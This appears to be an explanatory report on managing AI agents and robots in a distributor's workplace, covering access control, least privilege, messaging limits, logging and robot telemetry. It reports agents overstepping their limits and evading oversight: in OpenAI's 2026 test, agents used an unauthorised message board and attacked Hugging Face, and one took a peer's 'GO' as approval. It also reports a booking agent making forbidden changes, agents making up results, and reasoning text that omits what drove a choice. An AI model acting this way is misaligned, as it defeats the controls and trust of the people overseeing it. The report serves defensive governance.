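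Someone has to decide which doors a robot may open, just as with people. Human staff carry a badge, and an inspection robot at BASF's plant in Antwerp carries a radio tag. According to *Reliable RFID Access Control for Inspection Robots*, a page by Turck, which supplies the equipment, a reader at the robot's charging station continually sends out requests and picks up the robot's ID when it comes within range. The robot then gets access to the station, and the system closes the door after the robot has docked to keep others out.

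Other companies have tried to make robots work with buildings' existing door systems. t3n's 2024 article *Boston Dynamics* reported that the lock maker Assa Abloy was developing digital credentials that Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, would present to door readers over Bluetooth. The access company dormakaba ran a pilot with ANYbotics and LEGIC, an identification technology company, at GE Vernova's Whitegate power plant in Ireland, and *Autonomous robots access management in industry* reports that the test succeeded. In November 2026 dormakaba announced another pilot, with a cleaning robot from Terra Robotics at its site in Ennepetal, Germany. Moneycab's *Dormakaba testet mit Terra Robotics Zugangslösungen für Roboter* reports that the building's operator keeps control of the access rights there, which matters for accountability because a robot maker with that control could let its own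 machines into someone else's building.

Treating the robot's tag like a badge would leave security gaps. A badge usually has a photograph, so a colleague can notice when the wrong person is wearing it. Forty robots of one model look alike, and the door opens for a tag whether it is on the robot or in somebody's pocket. A person can also follow a robot through an open door, and the log will show only the robot. The distributor could compare the door log with the robot locations in the fleet software. If R-27's tag opens door 4 while R-27 is charging at the other end of the building, someone should check.

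### Whether to call an agent an employee

Because so much of this resembles hiring, some companies have gone further and called agents employees. In July 2024 Sarah Franklin, chief executive of the personnel software company Lattice, announced that customers would be able to create employee records for "digital workers" and give them training, goals, access to systems and a manager. Critics objected that this demeaned human staff, and Lattice dropped the plan within days. The dispute was mainly about status, and most of what Lattice proposed to record was sensible. The purpose, access and manager all have counterparts in the table above.

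Managing agents through the process used for employees is practical because firms already know how to bring in a new worker, give her a manager, review her access when she changes jobs and close her accounts when she leaves. An agent that goes through the same steps is less likely to end up with no one in charge of it. Microsoft makes a similar case for the cloud computers it offers for agents, which apply the identity, security and management controls customers already use for employees.

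The label causes confusion about responsibility when something goes wrong. If a clerk changes a standing order for the wrong clinic, she and her manager share responsibility, and the clerk can explain herself, apologise or face discipline. If an agent makes the same mistake, it can't take on the clerk's share, so someone else must, whether the person who wrote its instructions, the owner who let it change standing orders or the vendor that supplied the model. A manager who thinks of the agent as a subordinate who made a mistake may blame it and not look for the person responsible.

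Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. In a case decided in 2024, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. Calling the chatbot an employee wouldn't have helped the airline either, because the law commonly holds employers liable for what their employees do at work.

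Neither episode measures whether the word "employee" by itself makes managers careless about blame. But the distributor can get every benefit of the familiar process without using the word if it keeps agents in their own register and requires a human name in the owner field. It could still connect the register to its personnel system, so that when an owner resigns, the system prompts a search for a new owner.

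### When the register stops matching the workplace

An entry can become outdated as circumstances change. Suppose the distributor later lets CS-014 change standing orders, because customers who complain about gloves often want a different size. This work is among the riskiest tenth of tasks, which the firm checks most closely, and the agent's old entry prohibits it. The owner should review the entry before the change takes effect. The same review is needed before a change of model version, vendor or owner, and before a robot moves to aisles where more people walk.

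Shared logins are often the easiest fault to spot. An account used by two agents handles roughly twice as many tasks as one agent would, perhaps 500 a day when the firm expects 250 based on its register. The account may also sign in from two places at once, or issue credits and edit the website in the same minute. When something goes wrong, the firm can't tell which agent did it, and disabling the account stops both. If an agent uses an employee's own login, the firm can detect it when the account stays active while she is on holiday.

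Agents lose their owners when people leave or change jobs. The signs are approval requests that nobody answers, reviews that are months overdue, and an owner's name that no longer appears in the staff directory. Comparing the register with the directory every night would catch the missing names. The deputy takes over until the firm names a new owner. If neither a deputy nor a new owner is available, pausing the agent is safer than leaving it running.

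Access that remains after a project ends is harder to notice, because nothing seems to be wrong. A clerk who leaves hands in her badge and stops coming to work, but an agent from an abandoned trial may keep running every night, or its keys may sit unused until somebody steals them. The firm should look for keys no agent has used for a month and for sign-ins from any identity the register lists as retired. Disabling an account doesn't always cancel keys that other systems issued separately, so the retirement field has to name each of those keys. The firm should never give a retired agent's number to another agent, or old traces will point to the wrong one.

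A register can also stop working because its supplier changes it. Microsoft's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* told administrators that two pages for managing agents would disappear from the Entra administration site on 1 May 2026, and conceded that this was short notice. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) then set 15 June as the closing date for the old registration interface, after which agents nobody had re-registered would stop working. An employer that uses a vendor's register should keep its own copy and put the vendor's deadlines in the owners' calendars.

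The distributor's two missing robots went back to the manufacturer in the spring, but the warehouse manager never told the people who run the doors, so the robots' tags still open doors 3 and 4. Unless somebody erased their memory, the robots also left with a map of the warehouse.

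## Limiting what agents and robots can reach and whom they can contact

The threat of dismissal won't keep an agent out of files it shouldn't open, so the distributor's systems have to block anything it doesn't need to do. For CS-014, the customer service agent that credited the dental clinic £46 for two crushed boxes of gloves, the firm can limit what it can reach, what it can do without approval, which addresses it can contact and how long its access lasts. The tags of the two returned robots still open doors because nobody gave them an expiry date.

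### The access one complaint requires

Least privilege is the rule that a worker gets only the access its current task needs. To settle the clinic's complaint, CS-014 has to read one order, one photograph and the returns policy, and then issue one credit. It doesn't need to read other customers' orders or delete its own trace. The order system could enforce this by releasing only the order named in the ticket.

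Suppose the clinic's email had contained hidden text telling the agent to attach another customer's price list. If the agent couldn't open price lists, it couldn't send one, however it interpreted the text. Security specialists call the underlying problem a "confused deputy," in which someone without access gets a more trusted program to use its access on their behalf.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries wrote together, gives the example of a company whose agent for installing software updates can write almost anywhere on its computers. Someone outside the IT department asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. It does both, deleting the record of network traffic. The agent has more access than it needs to install updates, and no system checks whether the person asking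 is entitled to have logs deleted. For the same reason, CS-014 should be able to do only what both its own permissions and those of the person asking allow.

An agent with narrow access can miss problems that affect many orders. If CS-014 sees one order at a time, it can't notice that eleven other clinics have complained about gloves from the same pallet. A clerk handling returns would probably notice within hours. The distributor could catch some of these problems by letting another agent count complaints by product, without names or addresses.

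Nobody has a settled method for deciding in advance what an agent will need. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions may not be fully predictable, but don't offer an answer, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One rough approach would be to run CS-014 on two weeks of old complaints, list everything it opens, and have its owner cross out whatever it didn't need.

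Booth and colleagues also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data once an agent has combined it. A clinic's order dates and delivery instructions, which look harmless separately, may together show when the building is empty.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would go further and limit agents to low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. That would rule out much of the distributor's work with medical orders. A firm that uses agents for such work anyway should at least know that it is going against the agencies' advice.

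### Permissions that expire

Employees usually keep the same access for months, because renewing it for every task would waste their time. Software can request a new credential in a fraction of a second, so CS-014 could receive one when a ticket opens and lose it when the ticket closes.

The distributor could tie the agent's permission to the ticket, with a limit of a few hours in case the ticket never closes. A fixed time limit alone works less well, because a fifteen-minute permission would have run out while the agent was waiting for the supervisor to approve the clinic's credit. The supervisor's approval could create a second permission, for one £46 credit on that order.

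Permissions that expire quickly reduce what a thief can do with a stolen credential. If each of CS-014's 250 daily runs stays open for 20 minutes, and the runs are spread evenly over 24 hours, three or four are open at any moment. Somebody who stole all its live credentials could reach three or four orders instead of the whole customer file.

The order system also has to check the permission at every request. In another example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company checks a customer support agent's access only when the agent starts up. An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on, the agent keeps relying on the access decisions made at startup, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

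On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced a product that, according to the Japanese news site Mynavi News, grants an agent permissions for its current work and reduces or removes them when the work changes or ends. If the agent's behaviour starts to look risky, a companion feature can block it from writing data while still letting it read. These descriptions come from Microsoft, and an independent test would be more useful to a buyer.

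These checks make the work depend on the system that performs them. If the distributor's permission service stops for ten minutes, all 200 agents stop too. Letting them continue with old permissions would allow them to keep processing tickets but would bring back the weakness in the support agent example.

### Actions that wait for a person

The accounts system has to apply CS-014's £40 limit to the total credited on each order as well as to each credit. Otherwise the agent could get around the limit by splitting a £46 credit into two of £23, even if no one had told it to.

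The amount of money involved is a convenient but poor measure of an action's risk, because it leaves out whether anyone can undo the action. In an Australian case from August 2026 that involved no large sum, an AI assistant asked to book gym classes made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve them earlier than the rules allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo the change, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted in an alert based on an ABC News report. Requiring approval before any change to somebody else's booking would have caught the removal.

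The agencies' guidance says that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that misunderstands a task may also misjudge its risk. For CS-014, the actions needing approval might include credits above £40, changes to medical orders, and any message that sends a customer's photograph outside the firm.

The supervisor also needs to see the exact order, amount and recipient she is approving. If any of these changes afterwards, the approval should lapse. Otherwise she might approve a £46 credit for the clinic and the accounts system might pay it to another branch.

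Approval takes up staff time. If 1% of the distributor's tasks needed it and each request took two minutes, staff would spend almost 17 hours a day in total on approvals. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that several agents could jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, with people joining in only when the stakes are high. That would save time, but agents that run on the same model may well make the same mistake, so having a copy of CS-014 check its actions would add little.

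### Approved destinations

CS-014's allowlist could contain the order system, the returns policy, the accounts system and a mail server that delivers only to addresses in the customer's file. A blocklist permits every destination except those known to be bad, so it doesn't stop an agent from reaching a new bad one.

Firms can buy tools that limit what agents can reach. Microsoft extended its network controls in May to agents running on employees' own computers, according to the Japanese technology site @IT (2026). The company says the controls can restrict those agents to approved web destinations and filter risky file transfers.

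The list needs to be precise. If the distributor approved an entire public email service because the clinic uses it, CS-014 could email millions of strangers. The list also needs to be kept up to date, since an old entry may let agents reach a service they no longer need for their work.

Even a perfect list of approved destinations controls only where a message goes first. CS-014 may be blocked from the open internet while a file service on its list has access to it. Somebody therefore also has to check what each approved service can connect to.

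### Messages among 200 agents

Messages between agents can save a lot of work. If the stock agent tells the customer service agents that a forklift crushed a pallet of gloves, they can credit the affected clinics without asking each one for a photograph. If the distributor bans such messages, the customer service agents have to investigate each complaint without knowing about the accident.

Errors also spread between agents by the same route. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a small planning fault makes agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until the traffic strains the system. Some agents then make up results, which others accept as true. An outsider who takes over one agent can also exploit the other agents' trust in it.

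The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of agents. With n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each agent can pair with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. For example, 200 agents form 19,900 pairs, and adding one more agent creates 200 new pairs.

A central broker, a program that receives every message and passes on the permitted ones, needs only 200 connections. Small teams are another possibility.

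| Arrangement | Connections | Other agents that one faulty agent can message directly | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent may message any other | 19,900 | 199 | Nobody can set rules for so many pairs |
| 20 teams of 10, with no contact between teams | 900 | 9 | The stock team can't warn customer service |
| One central broker | 200 | 0 | If the broker fails, all messages stop |

The broker can check who sent a message, block messages between forbidden pairs and keep one log. But it can become a bottleneck if each check is slow. If each of the 50,000 daily tasks produced four messages, the broker would handle 200,000 a day, or about 2.3 a second. A program that only checks names and addresses could easily keep up. If another AI model had to read the messages one at a time, taking one second for each, it would read 86,400 a day and leave more than half waiting.

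The broker is also a single point of failure for security, because an attacker who took it over could read or alter everything. A standby broker would help with breakdowns but would give the attacker a second target.

The distributor could also control the form of messages. A stock agent might be allowed to send only a product code, a pallet number and a word from a fixed list, such as "damaged". Hiding an instruction in those three fields is much harder than hiding one in a paragraph. But the agent could not explain that only the top layer of boxes was crushed, so a person would have to handle unusual cases.

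### Notes left for later sessions

An agent usually starts a new session with no memory of the last one, unless a program saved some text for it to read. CS-014 might leave a note that the clinic prefers credit to replacement goods, so the clinic wouldn't have to explain this again in November. Other agents that share the folder could also use the note.

The notes an agent saves act as messages to later sessions. A mistaken note, or one that an outsider planted through an email, can affect hundreds of later tasks, and notes can pass on attitudes as well as facts. Banning notes would prevent this, but agents would then repeat work and irritate regular customers. A compromise is to keep each customer's notes separate, store facts in fixed fields, delete the notes after a few months, and prevent agents from writing in folders that belong to other jobs.

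These precautions cover only the folders the employer intended for agents' notes. Agents can also leave text in any service they can write to, and other agents may find it there.

### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It intended to keep the agents in the test apart from each other and from the internet. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

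The board acted as a central broker, so each of the 1,200 agents needed only one connection to reach the others, rather than separate links for the 719,400 possible pairs. No one at OpenAI was controlling what passed through the board. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how agents came to communicate through outside systems. An agent would leave a note in one, often as a memory aid, and other agents that found it would infer that they could communicate there. OpenAI doesn't consider communication between agents a problem in itself, and it gives some of its agents a tool for it. In July, however, agents with unrelated tasks were sharing discoveries and dividing up work without using such a tool.

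OpenAI had received warnings. An internal team noticed message board activity in late May, and on 27 June a security alert led responders to an improvised board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop, according to the company's technical report. The managers in charge of the response in early July didn't understand what the board meant. OpenAI repaired the affected service that month, which also wiped the board. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

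OpenAI had tested its isolation beforehand, but a test covers only the routes its designers thought of, on the day they ran it. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach shared services that had their own connections, so OpenAI concluded that the restriction was insufficient. It now limits those services too, puts two independent layers of network controls around risky work, and is building automated tests that regularly check whether the controls still work.

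The distributor could do something similar on a small scale. It would first list every service where two agents can both write or read. A program could then place a made-up order number where only CS-014 should be able to find it, and check every night whether any of the other 199 agents can retrieve it. Somebody needs the authority to stop the agents if one can, since in June OpenAI's staff found a channel that shouldn't have existed and let the work continue.

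In its reasoning, one agent identified an action against Hugging Face as unauthorised, and it paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as permission and went ahead. Other agents declined to take part. At the distributor, the accounts system should accept approval only from the supervisor's own account, so a message from another agent saying "approved" should have no effect on the £40 limit.

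The incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary office agents would behave this way, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills with many safeguards switched off, and an unreleased model was responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The company later found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

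The outside evidence also has limits. METR had three investigators at OpenAI for six days in total, and they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts. This covered most of the communication but not all of it. METR did not try to confirm OpenAI's own report, so the account of the missed warnings rests on the company's word, though it is easier to believe because it reflects poorly on the company.

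### Writing to people outside the firm

CS-014's job is mostly writing to outsiders, so the distributor can't forbid all outside contact. The distributor can let CS-014 reply only to the address a customer has registered. This prevents it from sending the clinic's photograph to a stranger who claims to be the clinic's new manager.

It also blocks some honest people, such as a nurse who complains from her own phone or a clinic that has changed its email provider. If 3% of CS-014's 250 daily tickets came from unfamiliar addresses, staff would have to confirm the sender and update the file for seven or eight tickets a day. To contact the courier about the damage, CS-014 would need another entry on the list, perhaps for a claims form that accepts only a parcel number and a description.

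Even with limits on its outgoing mail, the agent has to read complaints from anyone, including someone who has written instructions into one. It is therefore sensible to treat the text of an email as evidence about an order and not to let it widen the agent's access.

Employers have long relied on job titles and signatures to show outsiders what each employee may promise. An agent's letter has no such indication unless the firm adds one. If the firm stated in the letter that a person must confirm any credit above £40, the clinic would know how far to rely on it.

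### Robots on the warehouse network

R-27, one of the distributor's warehouse robots, needs Wi-Fi to receive jobs from the fleet software, but it doesn't need access to customers' orders or the payroll. Network engineers can put the robots on a separate network, with a gateway that passes only job instructions in one direction and status reports in the other. This makes it harder for someone who takes over a robot to reach the office computers, and for a virus on those computers to reach the robots.

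Sharing a network with a robot is risky. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* describes a study of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, by the security company Alias Robotics. The researchers found that the G1 sent some of its internal messages unencrypted, so others on the same local network could listen in. They also concluded that attackers could use a compromised G1 to attack other systems on that network.

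Separating the networks makes some work less convenient. An engineer can no longer check a robot from her office laptop, and every new data link between the order system and the fleet needs a change at the gateway. The robot must also stay safe when the connection drops, so R-27 should brake for the woman between the racks using only its own scanner.

Two nearby devices can connect over Bluetooth without going through the firm's network. Wireless flaws have allowed one robot to compromise another. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026), which summarises a Tech Times report, says that separate networks reduce the exposure but don't correct the flaws. Unitree acknowledged the vulnerabilities and said it had begun to address them. Most of its humanoids went to universities, research institutions and individual developers in 2025, so these findings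 don't establish that shelf-carrying robots have the same weakness.

The distributor could ask its robots' manufacturer whether Bluetooth can stay off except during maintenance. A technician would need a few minutes to turn it on. If the robots used direct wireless links to warn each other at blind corners, the firm would need another way to prevent collisions before switching those links off. Forty robots form 780 pairs, which is one reason to coordinate them through the fleet software rather than through direct links.

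Manufacturers often want a permanent connection for repairs and updates, and the robots may also send them data through it. An attacker who broke into the manufacturer's systems could then affect all 40 of the distributor's robots at once. The distributor could keep the connection closed and open it to a named technician for two hours after the warehouse manager agrees. Repairs would then take longer to start, especially at night. Security updates might also arrive late, so the distributor would have to schedule them, perhaps trying each one on two robots before the other 38.

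### When people may not talk at work

Banks limit communication among their human staff for a reason similar to the distributor's. Employees who advise on a merger know things that the bank's traders could use to make money illegally. Banks therefore put information barriers between the two groups, with separate offices, locked files and a compliance officer who decides when someone may cross. A 1988 US law requires securities firms to have written policies against the misuse of inside information.

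A bank's information barrier between bankers and traders resembles an allowlist with human approval, but it has to work on people who remember what they know. A banker could tell a trader about a merger over dinner, and the bank relies on the threat of dismissal or prosecution to stop her. With an AI agent, an employer can end the session and delete the agent's notes, which may make the barrier more complete. But information can accidentally cross the barrier if the employer lets agents on both sides use the same memory folder.

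Other employers have restricted talk to keep up the pace of work or to make organising harder. At Ford's factories between the world wars, workers who risked punishment for talking learned to speak without moving their lips, which became known as the "Ford whisper". The workers wanted company and, in many cases, a union, while the agents using the message board were mostly looking for ways to get a passing score. But in both cases the ban did not remove the reason for communicating, and the workers and agents found another channel.

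US law gives human workers a right to some of this communication. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", including by discussing their pay and conditions, with or without a union. An employer can expect people to work during working time, but it generally can't forbid them to compare wages during a break, or ban talk about a union while allowing talk about other subjects unrelated to work. The Act covers most private-sector employees, but it excludes supervisors, farm workers and independent contractors, among others, and doesn't treat software as an employee.

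The main reason for the protection depends on workers having interests of their own. A packer who asks for better pay on her own has little bargaining power, and she may not know that the man beside her earns more. Talking to colleagues helps her find out and lets them make demands together. CS-014 has no pay to compare and no conditions to improve, so a ban on messaging other agents does not deprive it of these benefits. The Act's other stated aim, reducing strikes that disrupt commerce, also applies only to workers who might strike.

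Workers' conversations also reveal hazards, and that benefit doesn't depend on the interests of whoever reports them. Somebody needs to know if R-27 keeps braking at a corner where people walk, or if CS-014 finds that the order system is changing glove sizes. This is a reason to give every agent and robot a channel to its owner that no other restriction can close, but not to let agents exchange messages that nobody can read.

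Employers also need to check whether their restrictions on agents restrict workers. Suppose a packer in a US warehouse uses the company's AI assistant to write to her colleagues about overtime pay. The employer may be able to limit the assistant to business use. But if it allows birthday messages and blocks only those that mention wages, it singles out discussion of pay, which section 7 protects. Limits based on destinations and types of data, such as customers' photographs, are less likely to cause that problem than a list of forbidden topics.

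## Recording what agents and robots do

An agent's permissions show only what it could have done on a given day, so the distributor needs a record detailed enough for someone who wasn't there to work out what it did. A robot's record also has to cover its physical surroundings, which makes the record much larger and more likely to include people who weren't involved in the job.

### The trace of a wrong credit

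CS-014's register entry lists one past incident. On 19 May 2026 the agent credited the wrong branch of Harbour Dental, a clinic with premises on Mill Lane and Station Road. The clinic's manager had written that three boxes of masks arrived wet at Station Road. This is a shortened version of the trace.

| Time | Entry | Content | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.02.10 | Identity | CS-014, run 19562; model version of 2 March; instructions, version 9 | Which agent did this, and which version needs correcting? |
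| 14.02.11 | Instruction | Email from Harbour Dental: three boxes of masks wet at Station Road | What did the customer ask for? |
| 14.02.14 | Tool call | Search for recent orders from "Harbour Dental" | What did the agent try to find? |
| 14.02.15 | Result | Order 7731, Mill Lane; order 7738, Station Road | Did it have the right information? |
| 14.02.19 | Data read | Order 7731, the customer's photograph, the returns policy | Whose data did it open? |
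| 14.02.24 | Reasoning text | "Order 7731 includes three boxes of masks, so it matches the complaint." | How did the model explain its choice? |
| 14.15.40 | Approval | Supervisor accepts the request "Credit £54 to Harbour Dental" | Who agreed, and what did she see? |
| 14.15.42 | Tool call | Credit £54 against order 7731 | What did the agent change? |
| 14.15.43 | Result | Accounts system confirms a credit to Mill Lane | Did the change go through, and what must staff reverse? |

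The search returned both orders, so the order system worked. The approval request gave the amount and the clinic's name but not the branch, so the supervisor couldn't have spotted the mistake. If the trace had recorded only "approved", the firm might have blamed her. Because the trace recorded the request's full wording, the firm can see that the request needs a field for the branch.

The program that carries out an agent's tool calls should log them, because the agent can report that it issued a credit when it didn't. Chan and colleagues suggest that the companies running the tools keep logs too. The distributor's accounts system could list every credit it issues under CS-014's name, and a program could compare that list with the traces each night. A credit without a trace would mean the firm had lost a record or somebody else had used the agent's credentials.

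Chan and colleagues also suggest logging how an agent manages its memory. Suppose CS-014 had read a saved note that Harbour Dental's orders always go to Mill Lane. The trace would have to include the note and the number of the run that wrote it. Otherwise, staff would correct the credit but leave the note that caused the error in the folder.

### What reasoning text can explain

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text can save an investigator hours, because it may show that the agent misread a date, obeyed an instruction hidden in an email or, as in the attack on Hugging Face, identified an action as unauthorised.

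But the model generates this text just as it generates letters to customers, and the text may leave out whatever determined the choice. CS-014 wrote that order 7731 matched because it included three boxes of masks. If order 7738 also included three, the masks don't explain why the agent chose one over the other. It may have picked Mill Lane because it came first in the list.

The firm can test this by replaying the task 20 times with the original list and 20 more with the two orders swapped. If the agent usually credits whichever branch comes first, position affected its choice, even though position did not appear in its reasoning.

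Anthropic researchers Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint to reach its answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The results show that a reason can affect an answer without appearing in the text, but the percentages shouldn't be applied to CS-014, because those models are now old and exam questions differ from complaints about masks.

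Some vendors also give customers only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out further details. Employers should keep whatever reasoning they receive, since it is often useful, but rely on tool calls and results to establish what happened.

Asking the agent afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because by 20 May CS-014 would have only the trace and any saved notes to work from. Any other model could also produce a plausible explanation from them.

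### What employers record about people

Employers already collect detailed records of human work. Software on an office computer can log keystrokes and take screenshots every few minutes. Warehouse scanners record how long a worker takes between items, and badges, phones and vehicles record where people are.

These records omit most of a person's reasoning. If a clerk had made the same mistake with Harbour Dental, a keystroke log would show that she searched for the clinic and opened the first order. Her manager would have to ask why she chose that order. She could remember the afternoon and answer follow-up questions, but she might not know the reason herself. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the right. None of them gave the pair's position as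 a reason.

An agent's trace may therefore contain more about how it reached a decision than a clerk's record does, although neither reliably explains the decision. The trace is also easier to collect, because whoever runs the agent can already see its inputs and outputs. To collect as much about the clerk, an employer would have to record her conversations and phone calls, which would also capture details of her private life.

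### What a robot's log contains

On 22 September, the wheels of the warehouse robot R-27 slipped on a spill. Its log shows the wheels turning while its position stayed the same, which distinguishes a slip from a motor failure. The battery reading rules out a loss of power. The software release and the date of the warehouse map show whether the trouble began after an update. The cause of each stop also matters, because stops for a person, an emergency button and a software fault need different responses.

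Logs from robots with legs or arms also include readings from every joint, such as angle, temperature and voltage. A knee motor that runs slightly hotter each week may need replacing before it fails and the robot falls on someone.

None of these measurements identifies the spill. A camera could identify it and also show whether the woman who stepped out from between the racks had a clear view of the robot. Recording sound is harder to justify. A microphone may help an inspection robot detect a leaking pipe, but on a robot that carries shelves it would mostly record the staff.

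*Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech robotics institute CIIRC, recommends a central record of who interacted with a robot, which commands it received and where it tried to connect. Without a record of the commands, the distributor couldn't tell whether R-27 had taken a wrong turn by itself or somebody had sent it there.

Fleet software also records the robots' jobs and what other robots were doing. R-27's own log might show that it waited for four minutes, while the fleet log shows that R-31 was blocking the aisle. If the fleet log shows six robots slipping at the same spot, the floor is a more likely cause than worn wheels. The distributor should keep both logs, because the robot can continue recording when its connection drops, and the fleet log survives if the robot is destroyed.

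### Ten gigabytes or a terabyte

The distributor's traces take up little space as text, but photographs and other documents might bring the average trace to 200 kilobytes. Fifty thousand traces a day would then take up 10 gigabytes a day, or about 1.8 terabytes over six months, which fits on a single disk.

Video needs far more storage than traces. A robot that sends video at 4 megabits a second for 16 hours produces 28.8 gigabytes. Forty robots would produce about 1.15 terabytes in one day, nearly two-thirds as much as six months of traces, and around 210 terabytes in six months. The warehouse Wi-Fi would have to carry 160 megabits a second throughout the working day.

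The robots could instead hold the last minute of video and save it only after a hard stop. If each robot made 20 such stops a day, the clips would total 24 gigabytes. But if a robot failed to detect someone and drove past without braking, it would save no video of the failure a safety investigator would most want to see. Keeping all the video for three days would give the person time to report the incident, and would take about 3.5 terabytes.

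### Full records or summaries

Chan and colleagues describe logs that range from summaries or samples to a detailed record of everything an agent does. More detail makes a log more useful, but also more intrusive, more expensive and harder to analyse. A program can also check actions as they happen without storing them. The table applies these levels of detail to the wrong credit.

| What the firm keeps | What it could learn about the mistake | What it would hold about people |
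|---|---|---|
| Nothing, after checking each action live | Nothing, unless the check caught it | Almost nothing |
| Daily totals or short summaries | That complaints about credits had risen | Little, unless a total concerns one person |
| Credits and changes to orders only | The order, the amount and who approved it | The supervisor's name and response time |
| Everything | That the search had returned both branches | The customer's email and photograph as well |

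A summary such as "credited Harbour Dental £54 for wet masks" would be accurate but useless here. However, most of the 50,000 daily tasks go well, and full records of them mainly collect information about customers and staff. Chan and colleagues would match the level of detail to the risk. The distributor could keep full records of tasks that move money or change medical orders, and record only the actions for the rest.

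An employer can also decide separately what to store and what people may read. Chan and colleagues distinguish totals, records with the names removed, and records that identify people. They also distinguish full access from access limited to approved searches or to requests that give a reason. The distributor's quality team could read a sample of records with the names removed, while an investigator would request run 19562 by number.

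### Where to store records, and for how long

Leaving traces with the vendor saves work, and the vendor may have technical details that the employer can't collect itself. But CS-014's vendor deletes emails and photographs after 30 days, so if Harbour Dental complained on day 40, the distributor would need its own copy. Keeping copies in a central store also lets the firm compare agents from different vendors, though a thief who got into it would find everything in one place.

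A vendor that promises not to keep logs may still hold data briefly. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google kept logs for 72 hours under its no-logging arrangement.

Some harm takes a long time to notice. Station Road's accountant might discover in December that £54 never arrived, but a six-month retention limit would have deleted the record in November. Chan and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an agent hires staff and its bias may become visible only over many appointments. They add that logs may have to outlast the agent, and that investigators may need to combine them with its successor's logs.

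Long storage also gives a thief more to steal and keeps information about people who may have expected it to be deleted. The law may set a minimum or maximum storage period. One compromise is to keep full traces for six months and then only the actions and approvals, for perhaps two years. After the full traces were deleted, the accountant could still learn which branch received the money in May, but not why.

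The agent should not be able to edit these records, or it might delete one on request, as in the Australian firewall example. CS-014 could have permission to add entries but not to change or remove them. Its owner, Ruth Callan, shouldn't be able to alter them either, because she may have a reason to hide a mistake.

The firm can make tampering easier to detect by linking the entries. A program calculates a short code from each entry and the previous entry's code. Changing one word in the approval at 14.15.40 would change that entry's code and every later one. Somebody who controlled the whole store could recalculate all the codes, so the firm should send the latest code each day to a separate system, perhaps its auditor's.

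The codes can show that nobody has changed an entry since the program wrote it, but not that the entry was true in the first place. Permanent records also make it hard to erase a customer's details when the firm should. The distributor could store photographs and names separately and put only their codes in the chain, so that it could delete a photograph without breaking the links.

### The status reports from a Unitree robot

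When a robot sends images to an outside service for object recognition, the employer may not be the only one with a copy. The images may reveal much more of a scene than the task requires, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of robot security and privacy. Encryption protects the images in transit, but the service still receives them.

The best-known dispute over such data concerns the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, examined a G1 and captured data just before the robot encrypted it. The robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds, covering its battery voltages and temperatures, orientation, joint states, running programs, and memory and processor use. Within five seconds of starting up, it connected to two servers, which he traced to China. He found no notice to users and no way to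 opt out.

The published evidence doesn't establish that the robot transmitted sound and images, although Mayoral-Vilches wrote that it did and Help Net Security reported that captured samples showed this. The sample report contains no sound or images. In *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter account of the same research, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) acknowledge that their limited inspection could not confirm such surveillance. They did find microphones, cameras and software that could stream video to the cloud.

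The figures for the volume of data don't agree either. Mayoral-Vilches gives a rate of 1.03 megabits a second to the main server, which would come to 77 megabytes over his ten-minute capture, but he reports a total of 187,378 bytes, about 400 times less. The rate may describe short bursts. The total equals less than half a second of video at the rate assumed for the distributor's robots, so this connection can't have been carrying a continuous feed of that kind. Two or three status reports would account for less than 15,000 bytes of the total, and the rest is unexplained.

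Unitree replied on 29 September 2025 that its robots work offline by default and go online only when the user authorises it, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). The company said that the robots then send basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's own region. Health status could include battery and joint readings, so the two accounts of what the robot sends may partly overlap, but they conflict over where the data goes and whether users agree to it.

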